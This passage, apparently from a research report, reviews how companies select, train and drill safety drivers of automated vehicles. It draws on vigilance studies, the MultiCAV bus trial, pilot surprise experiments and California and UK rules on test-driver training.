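Research on particular personality traits gives recruiters little guidance. *Individual differences in vigilance* (Shaw, Matthews and colleagues, 2010), which apparently describes the same 210 students, found that extraverts detected somewhat fewer targets. *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences* found that extraverts did better on a related monitoring task. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. *Predicting Performance, Subjective States And Coping Strategy In A Vigilance Task* found that the link between personality and performance changed with the type of task and the number of displays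 people had to watch. This evidence gives a company no good reason to think that rejecting extraverts would improve its crew.

A correlation can also miss a pattern that isn't linear. Calvert and colleagues cite a study of Indian bus drivers in which very high and very low susceptibility to boredom were both associated with more crashes. They suggest that easily bored drivers may seek out risks, while drivers at the other extreme may lose attention or fall asleep. If the same holds for safety drivers, choosing applicants who claim never to be bored would be a mistake.

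Conscientious safety drivers may be no better than others at staying focused. *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* found that conscientiousness correlated with how much people said their minds wandered, but not with a broader measure of sustained attention that also used their performance. Conscientious drivers may still be less likely to pick up a phone, which is partly how the employees in Google's early trial failed.

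### How much a good test would help

Weldon and Shingledecker's second study tested the whole battery, which by then took 45 minutes, on 462 people, who then spent an hour watching a simulated battlefield map. The map updated every second, and each update showed a tank's two gun barrels for a twentieth of a second. Depending on the version of the task, people had to report when the barrels differed in length or when both were too long.

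Weldon and Shingledecker say the battery could account for at least 33% of the differences in performance, and the short letter task was its most powerful part. *Predicting battlefield vigilance* (Matthews, Warm and colleagues, 2014) gives a range of 24% to 44% across four versions of the battlefield task, compared with less than 10% for typical standard tests. The two papers appear to describe the same 462 people, so they count as one result.

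Suppose a company hires the half of its applicants who score best. With a useless test, half of those hires would be above average at sustained attention. The table uses these percentages to show how much better the company could expect to do, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Differences the test accounts for | Correlation | Hires who are above average at sustained attention |
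|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 3%, as for impulsivity | 0.17 | 55% |
| 10%, the most that standard tests typically achieve | 0.32 | 60% |
| 24%, the battery at its weakest | 0.49 | 66% |
| 44%, the battery at its strongest | 0.66 | 73% |

If the battery worked this well for safety drivers, it would be worth using because it would raise the average quality of a large crew. But between a quarter and a third of the people selected with it would still be below average, and some high scores would be due to luck. A company could not treat one person's score as proof of reliability.

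The battery might also work less well for safety drivers than it did in the laboratory. People took it immediately before the task it was meant to predict, whereas a company wants to know how someone will perform months later. A formula fitted to one group also usually predicts less accurately for another. The battlefield task required a new judgement every second, while a safety driver may see nothing unusual for hours. *Selection For Vigilance Assignments* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2011) predicted people's vigilance from measurements of blood flow in the brain and from how they felt during a short set of tasks, but these were high-workload tasks too.

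Railways already select people for this kind of work. Calvert and colleagues list the tests that British rail companies use on would-be train drivers. One measures how well people respond to infrequent signals over a long period, and another how well they anticipate what will happen in a traffic scene. Employers treat the results as valid for five years unless a major life event occurs. The review does not report how well the scores predict safe driving, so this precedent is not evidence that the tests work.

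A long, uneventful simulator drive with a failure near the end would match the job more closely. In an experiment by Saxby and colleagues, which the review also describes, half an hour of monitoring a simulated automated car was enough to change people's state. One failure per applicant would give a very noisy measurement, but the drive would at least test the right activity.

### The MultiCAV bus trial

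Calvert and colleagues wrote their review for MultiCAV, a British project that ran an automated electric minibus in 2023 at Milton Park, a business park in Oxfordshire. The first service ran for five weeks on a 12-minute circuit of the park at up to 20 mph. The second ran for seven weeks between the park and Didcot Parkway railway station, a 10-kilometre round trip with large roundabouts, heavier traffic and a stretch at 40 mph. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) describes how the bus operator, First Bus, chose its safety drivers and what they thought of the job.

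First Bus advertised the role on a noticeboard at a depot west of London. It looked at applicants' driving experience, their collisions over the previous five years and the number of complaints about them from the public. It also wanted people with a positive attitude to the trial. The six drivers it selected had driven buses for 4 to 16 years, four of them for at least 12. First Bus did not use psychological tests. The drivers then had less than two days of training. There was no formal examination, but each driver had to complete at least two loops of the route without worrying the trainer.

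Flower and colleagues interviewed the trainer once and each driver twice, near the end of each service. Some drivers were frightened at first. One, who disliked how quickly the bus picked up speed, took over at every junction and roundabout. Others worried about how close it came to the kerb. Their confidence grew within weeks, partly because they had learned how the bus behaved and partly because the software had improved.

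By the second service, the safety drivers often took over for the sake of passengers or traffic. One often took manual control near the entrance to an old power station to stop the bus from braking harshly. None of the drivers recalled a takeover going badly.

All six said they never got bored and had no difficulty concentrating. They were less tired than after a normal bus shift, which they put down to shorter stints, fewer passengers and not handling cash, as well as the automation. They worked in pairs and at first planned to swap every two hours. They found this intense and changed to one hour, but within four days they had gone back to two, and most thought they could manage longer. By contrast, nearly all the Chinese safety drivers in the previous section said that supervising took more attention than driving.

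The most worrying evidence in the interviews is about drivers' trust in the bus. One driver described the bus going up onto the kerb at a roundabout. He did not take over immediately, because the bus often went close to the kerb and "it usually corrects itself". Another had learned to trust the bus until it began to cross the white line. Both may have judged the risk correctly, but they were waiting for more evidence of an error than they would have needed in their first week, and complacency could begin this way.

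Flower and colleagues conclude from this change that someone who trusts the vehicle too little during selection may trust it too much later. The results of an interview about attitude therefore soon go out of date, even if the applicant answers honestly and instruction later corrects any obvious misunderstandings.

### Why the interviews cannot show reliability

Safety drivers can remember the takeovers they made, but not the hazards they never noticed. If a driver's mind wandered for ten seconds while the bus drove correctly, nothing happened to make the lapse memorable. The drivers' statements about their concentration therefore can't be used to tell whether their attention was excellent or mediocre.

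To estimate a miss probability, the researchers would have needed to know how many dangerous failures occurred and how the drivers responded to each. They did not measure takeover times or track the drivers' eyes, and they acknowledge that the interviews cannot replace such measurements. They also had no comparison group, so even if the six drivers performed very well, there is no way to tell whether six picked at random from the same depot would have done worse.

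The drivers also had reasons to be positive in their interviews. First Bus had chosen them partly for their enthusiasm, they were proud to take part, and the interviewer noticed during the first service how much they wanted to continue. They still mentioned faults in the bus and their own early fear, so the interviews were not purely promotional.

According to the report, both services ran without a safety incident or near miss, despite the driver's story about the kerb. The distance was too short for this to be strong evidence of safety. Even if the bus had run all day, every day during the second service, it would have covered less than 5,000 miles. A bus and safety driver ten times as dangerous as an ordinary motorist would still have had about a 90% chance of completing 5,000 miles without a police-reported crash.

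The drivers also had to take over often. During the first service, three drivers reported doing so two to four times per circuit, or once every three to six minutes, in addition to the places where they always had to. Flower and colleagues recognise that the system's limitations may have made the drivers' task easier by keeping them involved. The trial is reasonable evidence that experienced bus drivers can learn the job quickly and enjoy it, and all six stayed for the second service. But it doesn't show how the same people would perform if they had to take over only once a month.

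### Whether professional driving experience transfers

There is a good case for hiring professional drivers. Their employers have already selected them and have years of records on their collisions, complaints and attendance. The drivers know how a large vehicle moves and what other road users tend to do. Safety drivers also have to drive well after taking over. The MultiCAV bus sometimes stopped so close behind a parked vehicle that the safety driver needed full steering lock to get round it, which is routine for a bus driver but might not be for a software engineer.

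Flower and colleagues conclude that experienced bus drivers can move into the role quickly and safely, and that a company hiring less experienced people might need stricter selection and more training. They think First Bus could skip psychological tests for this trial, but might need them if safety drivers have to supervise long periods of fully automated driving.

The objection is that driving by hand gives people very little practice at watching a machine. Calvert and colleagues explain this by distinguishing active fatigue, which comes from continuous work such as steering through London traffic all day, from passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring a system that rarely needs input. Saxby and colleagues produced both kinds in a driving simulator. They induced active fatigue with gusts of wind that people had to steer against, and passive fatigue with full automation. Only passive fatigue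 made people worse at braking or steering in an emergency.

Calvert and colleagues find it "very questionable" that the best conventional bus drivers will also be the best supervisors, because someone who copes well with too much to do may cope badly with too little. They cite Brookhuis and de Waard, who tested 25 professional bus drivers in a simulator and concluded that an ordinary licence should not automatically qualify someone to drive a semi-automated vehicle. Brookhuis and de Waard wanted a compulsory simulator test, as in aviation.

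Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from fatigue, even in ordinary driving. In a survey of 1,353 London bus drivers cited in the review, 17% said they had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous year. Long commutes and rotating shifts probably explain much of this, and a test programme with better hours might avoid it. But it's still hard to argue that being a professional is enough to keep a driver alert.

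Experience may also give people the wrong expectations. Most of the MultiCAV drivers said they could supervise for longer than two hours because they were used to driving a normal bus for four. Flower and colleagues accordingly advise that longer shifts may be possible in similarly stimulating surroundings. Laboratory evidence on vigilance suggests more caution, since people can become worse at detecting hazards well before the end of the first hour. The drivers were also judging how long they could supervise by how tired ordinary driving made them.

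Professional driving experience probably helps most with deciding what to do and then controlling the vehicle. It may also help a driver predict trouble, since a bus driver will recognise a badly positioned bus sooner than most people. There is much less reason to expect it to help someone keep watching through an uneventful afternoon, so a company that hires bus or lorry drivers for their skill should still test their attention.

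A company could fairly easily compare experienced bus drivers with ordinary motorists. It could put both groups through the same hour of automated driving in a simulator, introduce an unannounced failure late in the session, and record how many people in each group prevented the crash. Calvert and colleagues found little academic research on people who supervise automated buses, and MultiCAV could not make this comparison because it recruited only experienced drivers.

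## Initial and refresher training

Even an excellent motorist who is newly hired as a safety driver doesn't yet know how the prototype behaves or what to do when it fails. The time spent teaching this has varied widely. Google gave the employees in its early trial two hours of training, and the MultiCAV bus drivers had less than two days. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public education campaign, Waymo's drivers trained for several weeks in the classroom and the car, and had to pass tests in both manual and automated driving.

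Even good training wears off. A safety driver who learns in January to swerve around an obstacle may not need to do it on the road until November, if at all. A company therefore has to decide what to teach drivers at the start, what to have them practise again, and how often.

### The training sequence

AVSC recommends starting with ordinary driving and building up to supervising the prototype in traffic. Trainees begin in the classroom with traffic law, stopping distances and defensive driving. They also learn how to stay alert and notice when their attention is slipping. AVSC also wants them to know what the unmodified car can do, such as brake automatically in an emergency.

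Trainees then drive manually on a closed course, where they practise smooth braking, evasive manoeuvres and keeping control of the car afterwards. Next they drive manually in or around the company's planned test area, and deal with junctions, merging traffic and aggressive road users. To complete this stage, they must pass a written exam and demonstrate their driving to an experienced instructor.

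Safety drivers start on the automated driving system only after this. In the classroom, they learn how to engage and disengage it, what each sensor does well and badly, and how to communicate with a second crew member. AVSC's reason for teaching them about sensors is trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust in the system to how well it performs in the current conditions. For example, a safety driver who knows that low sun can blind a camera has a reason to watch more closely at sunset.

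Back on the closed course, actors perform scripted actions around the car so that trainees can see how it normally responds. Trainers then create situations that the system cannot handle, or run it in a degraded state, so that trainees have to take over. Trainers also test them at random moments to make them more aware of their own attention. Simulators can help with scenarios that would be dangerous to stage, although they don't fully reproduce the feel of driving. Trainees who do not pass a second written test and an assessment on the closed course must stay off public roads.

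The last stage is supervised work in traffic. Trainees may begin by riding along or acting as the second crew member, and experienced staff then check their skills on increasingly difficult roads. SAE International also recommends pairing novices with experienced testers so that the novices learn how to react in different situations. Favaro and colleagues describe a scheme at Waymo in which new safety drivers first work with a colleague on board. They need a further assessment before they can work alone, and may then do so only with certain software releases.

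This order is sensible because a trainee who is still learning how hard the car can brake should not also have to judge whether the software has detected a cyclist. But AVSC sets no pass marks, and each company writes and marks its own tests. Trainees also know when they are being tested, so a pass is better evidence of skill than of attention. It also reflects the driver's performance on only one day, with one version of the software.

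### Why skills fade

People gradually lose skills they don't use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles, found that after more than a year without practice, people performed on average 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had after training. If performance follows a bell curve, that drop would take the average person to a level that about 92% of the group had exceeded when training ended.

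People lost less skill on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on tasks that depended on speed than on those that depended on accuracy.

Airline pilots show a similar pattern. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

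The experiment tested only sixteen pilots and didn't measure how well they had flown earlier in their careers, so it can't show exactly how much skill each had lost. But together with the meta-analysis, it suggests that a safety driver is more likely to lose the ability to work out what is going wrong than the ability to press the brake. In the street example from the first section, a driver who had lost some of that ability would be worse at predicting that the car will not yield to the cyclist and at deciding what to do about it.

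Unlike these pilots, safety drivers drive manually quite often, between tests or after a takeover, which keeps their ordinary steering and braking in practice. They get much less practice at emergency manoeuvres and at diagnosing unfamiliar failures.

AVSC suggests defensive driving, staged failures, evasive manoeuvres and "other relevant courses" for refresher training. Most of these involve handling the car. The evidence on skill decay suggests giving at least as much time to diagnosis, for example by showing safety drivers recordings of the car approaching a hazard and asking them whether the car is about to make a mistake.

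### How often to repeat the training

AVSC recommends refresher training "periodically" but does not give an interval. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) does not give one either, and the refresher training it describes is for staff who stage near-collisions on Waymo's test tracks rather than safety drivers.

The meta-analysis gives a rough basis for setting the interval between refresher sessions. Suppose safety drivers finish their training one standard deviation above the company's minimum standard, and an unpractised skill declines steadily by 1.4 standard deviations over a year. The average driver would reach the minimum after 1 ÷ 1.4 of a year, or between eight and nine months. If drivers started only half a standard deviation above the minimum, they would reach it in a little over four months.

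These figures are probably too generous in one respect, because about half of the crew would drop below the minimum before the average driver did. They may be too strict in another, because the result for "more than a year" includes people who had gone much longer without practice. Many of the tasks in the meta-analysis were also quite unlike driving. A company with no data of its own could reasonably start with refreshers every three or four months and lengthen the interval if its drivers still perform well when they come back for one.

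The right interval also depends on how much practice the job provides. At the 100 miles a day assumed earlier, the safety driver of a vehicle that fails dangerously every 1,000 miles will face a failure every ten working days. If one failure in ten calls for swerving instead of braking, the driver will have to swerve about once every five months. Once the vehicle fails a tenth as often, that will drop to about once every four years. An annual refresher might be a useful supplement at first, but it would provide nearly all of the driver's practice after the vehicle improves. Refreshers should therefore become more frequent as the vehicle gets better.

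None of this is direct evidence about safety drivers, but a company could collect some without much difficulty. It could randomly assign its drivers to return for refresher training after three, six or twelve months, and test how each driver handles an unexpected failure on a closed course before any retraining. If the twelve-month group did clearly worse than the three-month group, a year between refreshers would be too long. Testing the drivers only at the end of the refresher would hide any loss of skill, since they would all have just practised.

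### Refresher and remedial training

Refresher training is for every safety driver, while remedial training is for those who have broken a rule, done badly in a review or been away from testing for a long time. AVSC allows for full or partial retraining in remedial cases and warns companies not to treat the two kinds of training as the same.

A company that relied only on remedial training would miss much of the decay in its drivers' skills. When a driver gets worse at something the job almost never requires, there is usually no lapse to trigger retraining until a real emergency. Refreshers alone aren't enough either, because a driver who keeps taking over too late needs immediate help with that problem, and the next general course may be three months away.

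Retraining also has to address the cause of the problem. Favaro and colleagues list retraining among the responses to drivers who repeatedly become tired at work, but they also suggest that employers review those drivers' schedules. A course on sleep won't much help a driver who is falling asleep because of a badly timed night shift.

Extended absence is harder to define than a broken rule. A safety driver who has been away for six weeks may have lost little driving skill but missed several versions of the software. It would make sense for refresher training to assess their driving briefly and focus mostly on how the car's behaviour has changed.

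### What a software update changes

Safety drivers learn what to expect from a prototype by watching it. Suppose that for months the car has stopped well behind parked vans when there is oncoming traffic, and an update then makes it edge out slightly first for a better view. A driver who doesn't know about the change may take over every time, and the engineers will learn nothing about the new behavior. More dangerously, the driver may get used to the edging and then fail to react when the car edges out and keeps going.

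An update can also remove a warning that drivers rely on. If the old version hesitated before most of its mistakes, drivers may have learned to get ready when the car hesitated. A new version that makes fewer mistakes but doesn't hesitate before them would give drivers less notice, so an update that improves the car can make safety drivers worse at supervising it.

Safety drivers can't learn about an update's dangerous failures just by driving. If the company updates the software weekly and each vehicle has one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles, a driver who supervises 500 miles a week will encounter a failure in only about one version in 20. A fleet of 100 such vehicles would have about five of these failures a week, but someone has to tell the other drivers about them.

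AVSC recommends a briefing at least daily, and before every trip if updates or assignments change often enough. Its list for the briefing has four parts:

- what has changed since the crew's last test, including new behaviours
- the system's known limitations
- the plan for the test, including the route or area, road conditions and the weather forecast
- what to do after an incident, and whom to contact

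Listing the changes since "the crew's last test" matters because a briefing on only the latest version would leave a gap for anyone coming back from holiday. AVSC also wants the list to explain the functional impact of each update, meaning what the car will do differently on the road. A safety driver can learn what to expect and when to intervene from "The car may now cross the centre line by up to half a metre before giving way", but almost nothing from "Improved path planning".

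A good briefing would also cover what the company doesn't know. If the engineers have seen a fix work in simulation but not yet in traffic, drivers should keep watching for the fault. Otherwise a briefing can make them trust the car too much, as happened with the Chinese safety driver who nearly hit an obstacle in a car that an engineer had described as fixed.

Engineers sometimes even tune the software during a trip. SAE International recommends allowing this only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. The safety driver should hear about the change before the car starts driving itself again.

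But hearing about a limitation may not be enough, as another of the Chinese drivers found with the low objects that his car's radar often missed. When the vehicle's behaviour changes substantially, a company should let its drivers see the new behaviour on a closed course and practise taking over. AVSC recommends periodic written tests on the current hardware and software, but these check only what drivers know.

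### Experiments on takeover training

Controlled experiments suggest that a little training improves people's first takeovers. In *How does training effect users' attitudes and skills needed for highly automated driving?* (2019), Ebnali, Hulme and colleagues compared simulator training and video training with no training among people new to highly automated cars. The trained drivers generally responded faster to takeover requests.

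*Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems, 2017) reports a driving-simulator experiment with four groups. One group read a description of takeover requests, another experienced one, a third did both and the last did neither. Everyone then went through two takeovers. Preparation helped more in the first than in the second, presumably because the unprepared drivers had learned from the first.

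The people who had no preparation also trusted the automation most, both before and after using it. This suggests that showing people when a system needs help can keep them from overestimating it. The finding doesn't show that their trust stays at a sensible level after months of uneventful driving.

Faster takeovers aren't always better. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) measured both the speed and quality of takeovers in a simulator. Each of 57 drivers faced nine takeovers on a motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. They did a memory task while the car drove itself. When the car issued a takeover request, they had seven seconds to change lanes before reaching a collision ahead. The traffic and the difficulty of the memory task varied, and 466 takeovers yielded usable data.

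Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. Drivers with more spare capacity generally took a better path around the obstacle and rated their own takeovers more highly.

Liang and colleagues did not train one group and compare it with another, so their results don't show that training would increase spare capacity. They do show that a training experiment should measure both whether safety drivers respond quickly enough and whether they choose the right response. A course that taught people to brake the instant they felt unsure might shorten their reaction times but cause more rear-end collisions.

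All three experiments also gave people an alert. In the Liang experiment, the request came within a minute of the start of each drive, with three beeps and a message on the windscreen. A safety driver may have been watching for an hour and has to notice the danger without an alert. Training could well help with this, but faster responses to alerts are only weak evidence that it does. A better experiment would compare trained and untrained people on a silent failure near the end of a long drive, and test them again a few months later.

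### Whether mature prototypes need less training

A company may be tempted to train its safety drivers less as its prototype improves, and industry guidance offers some support for this. According to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the 2019 edition of SAE J3018 distinguished between the skills needed for early and more advanced prototypes, and recommended training in emergency handling and evasive driving for drivers who supervise early ones.

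The case for the distinction is fairly strong on driving skill alone. An early prototype may suddenly swerve or brake hard for no reason, and the driver has to regain control. A later one will seldom do anything so violent. Its mistakes are more likely to resemble those of an ordinary motorist, such as pulling out when it should wait, and ordinary braking may be enough to correct them. A large test fleet also needs many safety drivers, and training them all to specialist test-driver standard would be expensive.

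Favaro and colleagues accept that this may be true of the system's technical limitations, but they warn against applying the same reasoning to fatigue and complacency. The safety driver has less to do as the car improves, so training for a mature prototype would need to give these problems more attention. Failures are also rarer in mature vehicles, so their drivers get less practice on the job and forget more between refreshers.

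Some arithmetic shows where the two sides differ. A vehicle that fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles will have 1,000 such failures in a million miles. Training that cut the driver's chance of missing a failure from 2% to 1% would prevent ten crashes over that distance. If the vehicle failed only once every 10,000 miles, the same improvement would prevent one crash, so the training would seem less valuable. But if drivers of the better vehicle have relaxed and now miss 20% of failures, training that cut this to 10% would again prevent ten crashes.

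The disagreement therefore depends on how much attention deteriorates as the vehicle improves, and on whether training can reduce that deterioration. The evidence on training is not very encouraging, since neither a warning about the low-prevalence effect nor Google's two-hour course solved the problem. If training can't improve attention much, Favaro and colleagues would still be right about the danger, but shorter shifts and monitoring might be better remedies than more training.

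A company could combine the two positions by spending less training time on recovery from violent swerves once its vehicle no longer makes them, and more on subtle failures, software changes and regular practice. But it should not treat "late-stage" as a permanent label, because a car that rarely fails in one city may fail much more often in another, and a major update may bring back failures that the company had stopped training people for.

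### What the law requires

California has a specific training rule. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new regulations for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Section 227.36 of the regulations, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires every company that tests with safety drivers to maintain a training programme with three elements:

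- instruction on the technology, including time behind the wheel with an experienced driver who explains what the system can and cannot do
- defensive driving, with practical experience of recovering from hazardous situations
- instruction that matches the driver's experience with that type of system to the system's technical maturity

The last of these does not settle the dispute over mature prototypes. A company could cite it as a reason to give drivers of a mature system less training or different training.

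Companies must send the DMV an outline of the course and report any material changes to it within ten business days. They must also certify that each driver has completed the course and give the completion date. Section 227.36 does not require a final exam or set an interval for refreshers. The rules for remote drivers do require an assessment and certification for each type of task.

A California company could therefore comply with section 227.36 by training each driver once. But section 227.32 requires safety drivers to know the limitations of the technology and to be able to operate the vehicle safely in all the conditions in which they test it. Drivers would find it hard to keep meeting that requirement if the company didn't tell them about software updates.

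*The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that a non-statutory code of practice still governs safety-driver trials in the United Kingdom, even though Great Britain now has a legal scheme for pilots with no safety driver. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the government's guidance for applicants to that scheme, describes the person needed for an ordinary trial as "ready, able and willing" to resume control.

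An earlier version of the code, *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling*, stated that safety drivers must monitor both the road and the vehicle's systems, and be able to take over even without a prompt from the system. It left responsibility for safety with the organisation running the trial. The government revised the code on 24 June 2026, partly to make the requirements for safety drivers simpler and clearer, according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). A company planning a British trial should check its training against the revised code, because a programme based on the previous version may be out of date.

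## Proficiency drills and staged failures

A training record shows that a safety driver has completed a course, but not whether the driver would catch a failure. A company can find that out by waiting for real failures, which become rarer as the vehicle improves, or by staging them. A proficiency drill is a staged event with a defined correct response. Many drills use fault injection, deliberately making the automated driving system err so that the safety driver has to respond.

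A drill needs a trigger, a correct response, a time limit and a score. The trigger is the event that starts the drill, such as a false steering command. The time limit is how long the driver has to respond in time to prevent a crash. The company should set the scoring rules beforehand so that the score doesn't rest only on an instructor's impression.

A drill can train a safety driver or test how the driver would handle a real failure. The instructor can announce a training drill, explain it and repeat it until the driver gets it right, but any hint or rehearsal spoils the result of a test. Employers can also stage events during ordinary work to keep people watching, as airports do with baggage screeners.

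### A steering fault, step by step

AVSC recommends fault injection on closed courses but does not describe a drill, so the details here are illustrative. Suppose a test car is driving itself at 40 km/h down the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. The company wants to know what its safety drivers would do if the software suddenly steered towards the next lane.

1. Set the limits. Engineers cap the size of the false command, clear the course, and check that turning the wheel or pressing the brake returns control to the driver. A specialist test driver tries the fault first.
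2. Let the driver settle. The safety driver supervises ordinary laps without knowing when a fault will come or what it will be.
3. Inject the fault. At a random moment, the software replaces the correct steering command with one that accelerates the car sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared. It also records the time.
4. Record the response. The correct one is to steer back into the lane and slow down.
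5. End the drill. If the driver has done nothing by the time the car reaches a marked line, an instructor with a second set of controls stops it.
6. Review the recording with the driver.

The time limit depends on how much room the car has. A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side and crosses the lane line after about 1.8 seconds. The driver has to act sooner because the car keeps drifting during the correction. If the correction is three times as strong as the fault, it must begin within about 1.5 seconds to keep the car in its lane, and within about 2.2 seconds to miss a similar car in the middle of the next lane.

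In a simulator, engineers can send the same command to a simulated car, put a lorry in the next lane and let a missed fault end in a collision. But a simulator gives a weaker sense of motion, which matters for a steering fault because a driver on a real road may feel the car lean before seeing it drift. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, used a gaming steering wheel and pedals in front of three screens. A simulator like that can test whether a driver notices the drift by eye, but it tests poorly how smoothly the driver would recover a real car. On a closed course, the car moves realistically, but the driver knows that the next lane is empty.

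Instructors must also decide how far to let a fault develop before the driver responds. Landman (2023) compared two ways of teaching pilots to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The first group brought on the stall themselves and so experienced how it developed. The second group started from a paused stall and had to recover as soon as the simulator resumed. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively and felt more time pressure. They were also somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. A safety driver might learn to recognise a steering fault by watching it develop, but would also need practice at responding immediately.

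### What to record

Four measurements cover most of what a company would want to know from the steering drill.

| Measurement | How to take it | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | From the false command to the driver's first steering or braking input | Slow noticing or hesitation |
| Time to stable control | From the false command until the car is straight, in a lane and at a safe speed | Overcorrection, or confusion about who is driving |
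| Choice of response | Whether the driver steered back and slowed down, or did something else | Poor judgement |
| Needless takeovers | Takeovers on laps where the car did something unusual but correct | Excessive caution |

A company that recorded only the time to first action could reward drivers who react quickly but brake poorly. Zhou and colleagues also calculated how close each driver came to hitting the car in front. They compared ordinary takeovers with takeovers in which the car kept half of the control. One driver braked 0.8 seconds sooner when sharing control, but braked less effectively and came closer to a collision.

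Measuring needless takeovers requires laps with no fault. On such a lap, the car might steer gently around a pothole, which a driver could mistake for the start of a steering fault. If every odd movement in a drill is a real fault, a driver who grabs the wheel at every twitch will get a perfect score. That driver would disrupt ordinary testing and might occasionally cause a crash.

The choice of response is the hardest of the four to score, but the score doesn't have to depend on an examiner's opinion. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, turned the official procedure for recovering from a stall into four pass-or-fail rules that a computer could apply to the simulator's data. One rule, for instance, required the pilot to start by pushing the nose down and make no strong roll or rudder input within two seconds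 of doing so. A company could write similar rules for the steering drill, such as no hard braking before the driver begins to steer back.

### Expected and unexpected emergencies

The main weakness of drills is that drivers expect them. Even if a safety driver doesn't know which lap will contain the fault, arriving at a test track is a strong hint that something will go wrong, a hint the driver wouldn't have two hours into an uneventful shift.

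The best evidence on how much this matters comes from airline pilots, who regularly practise emergencies in simulators. Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not practised. Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills give pilots no practice at recognising an emergency in its many possible forms.

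A company that tested these pilots only with the familiar versions would have concluded they were flawless. But the unfamiliar versions were both new and unexpected, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from surprise alone.

Landman and colleagues isolated the effect of surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a moving simulator. A sudden tailwind cut the aircraft's airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. In one run, the pilots knew they would stall as they crossed a landmark. In the other, the researchers had told them that the stall exercises were over and that a new part of the experiment, on spatial disorientation, had begun. The researchers also asked them to look away from the instruments and rate how sick they felt just as the stall started. Half the pilots did the surprise run first.

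| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly when they expected the stall | When they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down long enough to avoid stalling again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When the stall was unexpected, 14 of the 20 pilots followed less of the procedure than when they expected it, and none followed more. The average time to first action rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Pilots got the first move wrong 20% of the time in the expected stall and 70% in the unexpected one, so a company that tested only the expected stall would have underestimated the error rate.

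Landman and colleagues warn that part of the delay came from making the pilots look away, so surprise alone might add less than two seconds. But safety drivers also look away from the road, for instance to check a dashboard display, and in the steering example even a small delay is dangerous. A driver who starts correcting after 1.5 seconds stays in the lane, while one who starts 0.7 seconds later only just misses the other car.

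The pilots' practice was also brief, and Landman and colleagues can't rule out that thorough training would make people resistant to surprise. On the other hand, the pilots had practised recovering from stalls earlier in the same session, whereas a safety driver may not have practised for months. Every pilot, including those who scored poorly for procedure, recovered without a dramatic loss of height. The results are strong evidence that scores from expected drills are too optimistic, but a company can't use them to work out how far to mark down its own drivers' scores.

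### Practice with more variety

If surprise makes people perform worse, a company might train them for it. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman et al., 2018) tested whether unpredictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar type of aircraft for about half an hour. One group knew before every run what would fail and practised each kind of failure several times in a row. For the other group, the researchers mixed the failures together, varied the wind and the timing, and at first told the pilots only that something would go wrong.

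Both groups then faced an unexpected combination of the two failures at a different airport. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots in the predictable group, four lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group added power when the aircraft stopped responding to their roll controls, which made the problem worse.

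Two control tests make this result more convincing. The groups did about equally well in a landing that tested manual skill, so the result was not simply due to better aircraft handling. They also did about equally well when the airspeed indicator failed, a fault neither group had practised. Varied practice apparently helped the pilots apply what they had learned about engines and rudders, but didn't make them better at handling surprises in general.

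For safety drivers, this suggests mixing steering faults with missed pedestrians, sudden braking and failures to yield, so that the same response is not always right. It also suggests that practising steering faults would do little to help a driver catch a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify several of the faults during practice but did better later. An instructor who judged the two courses by how quickly trainees identified faults during practice would probably have chosen the worse one. This is another reason to keep scores from teaching drills separate from scores meant to measure reliability. The experiment was small, and because the surprise test came soon after the practice, it did not measure whether the benefit would last until the next refresher.

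### Threat images in airport screening

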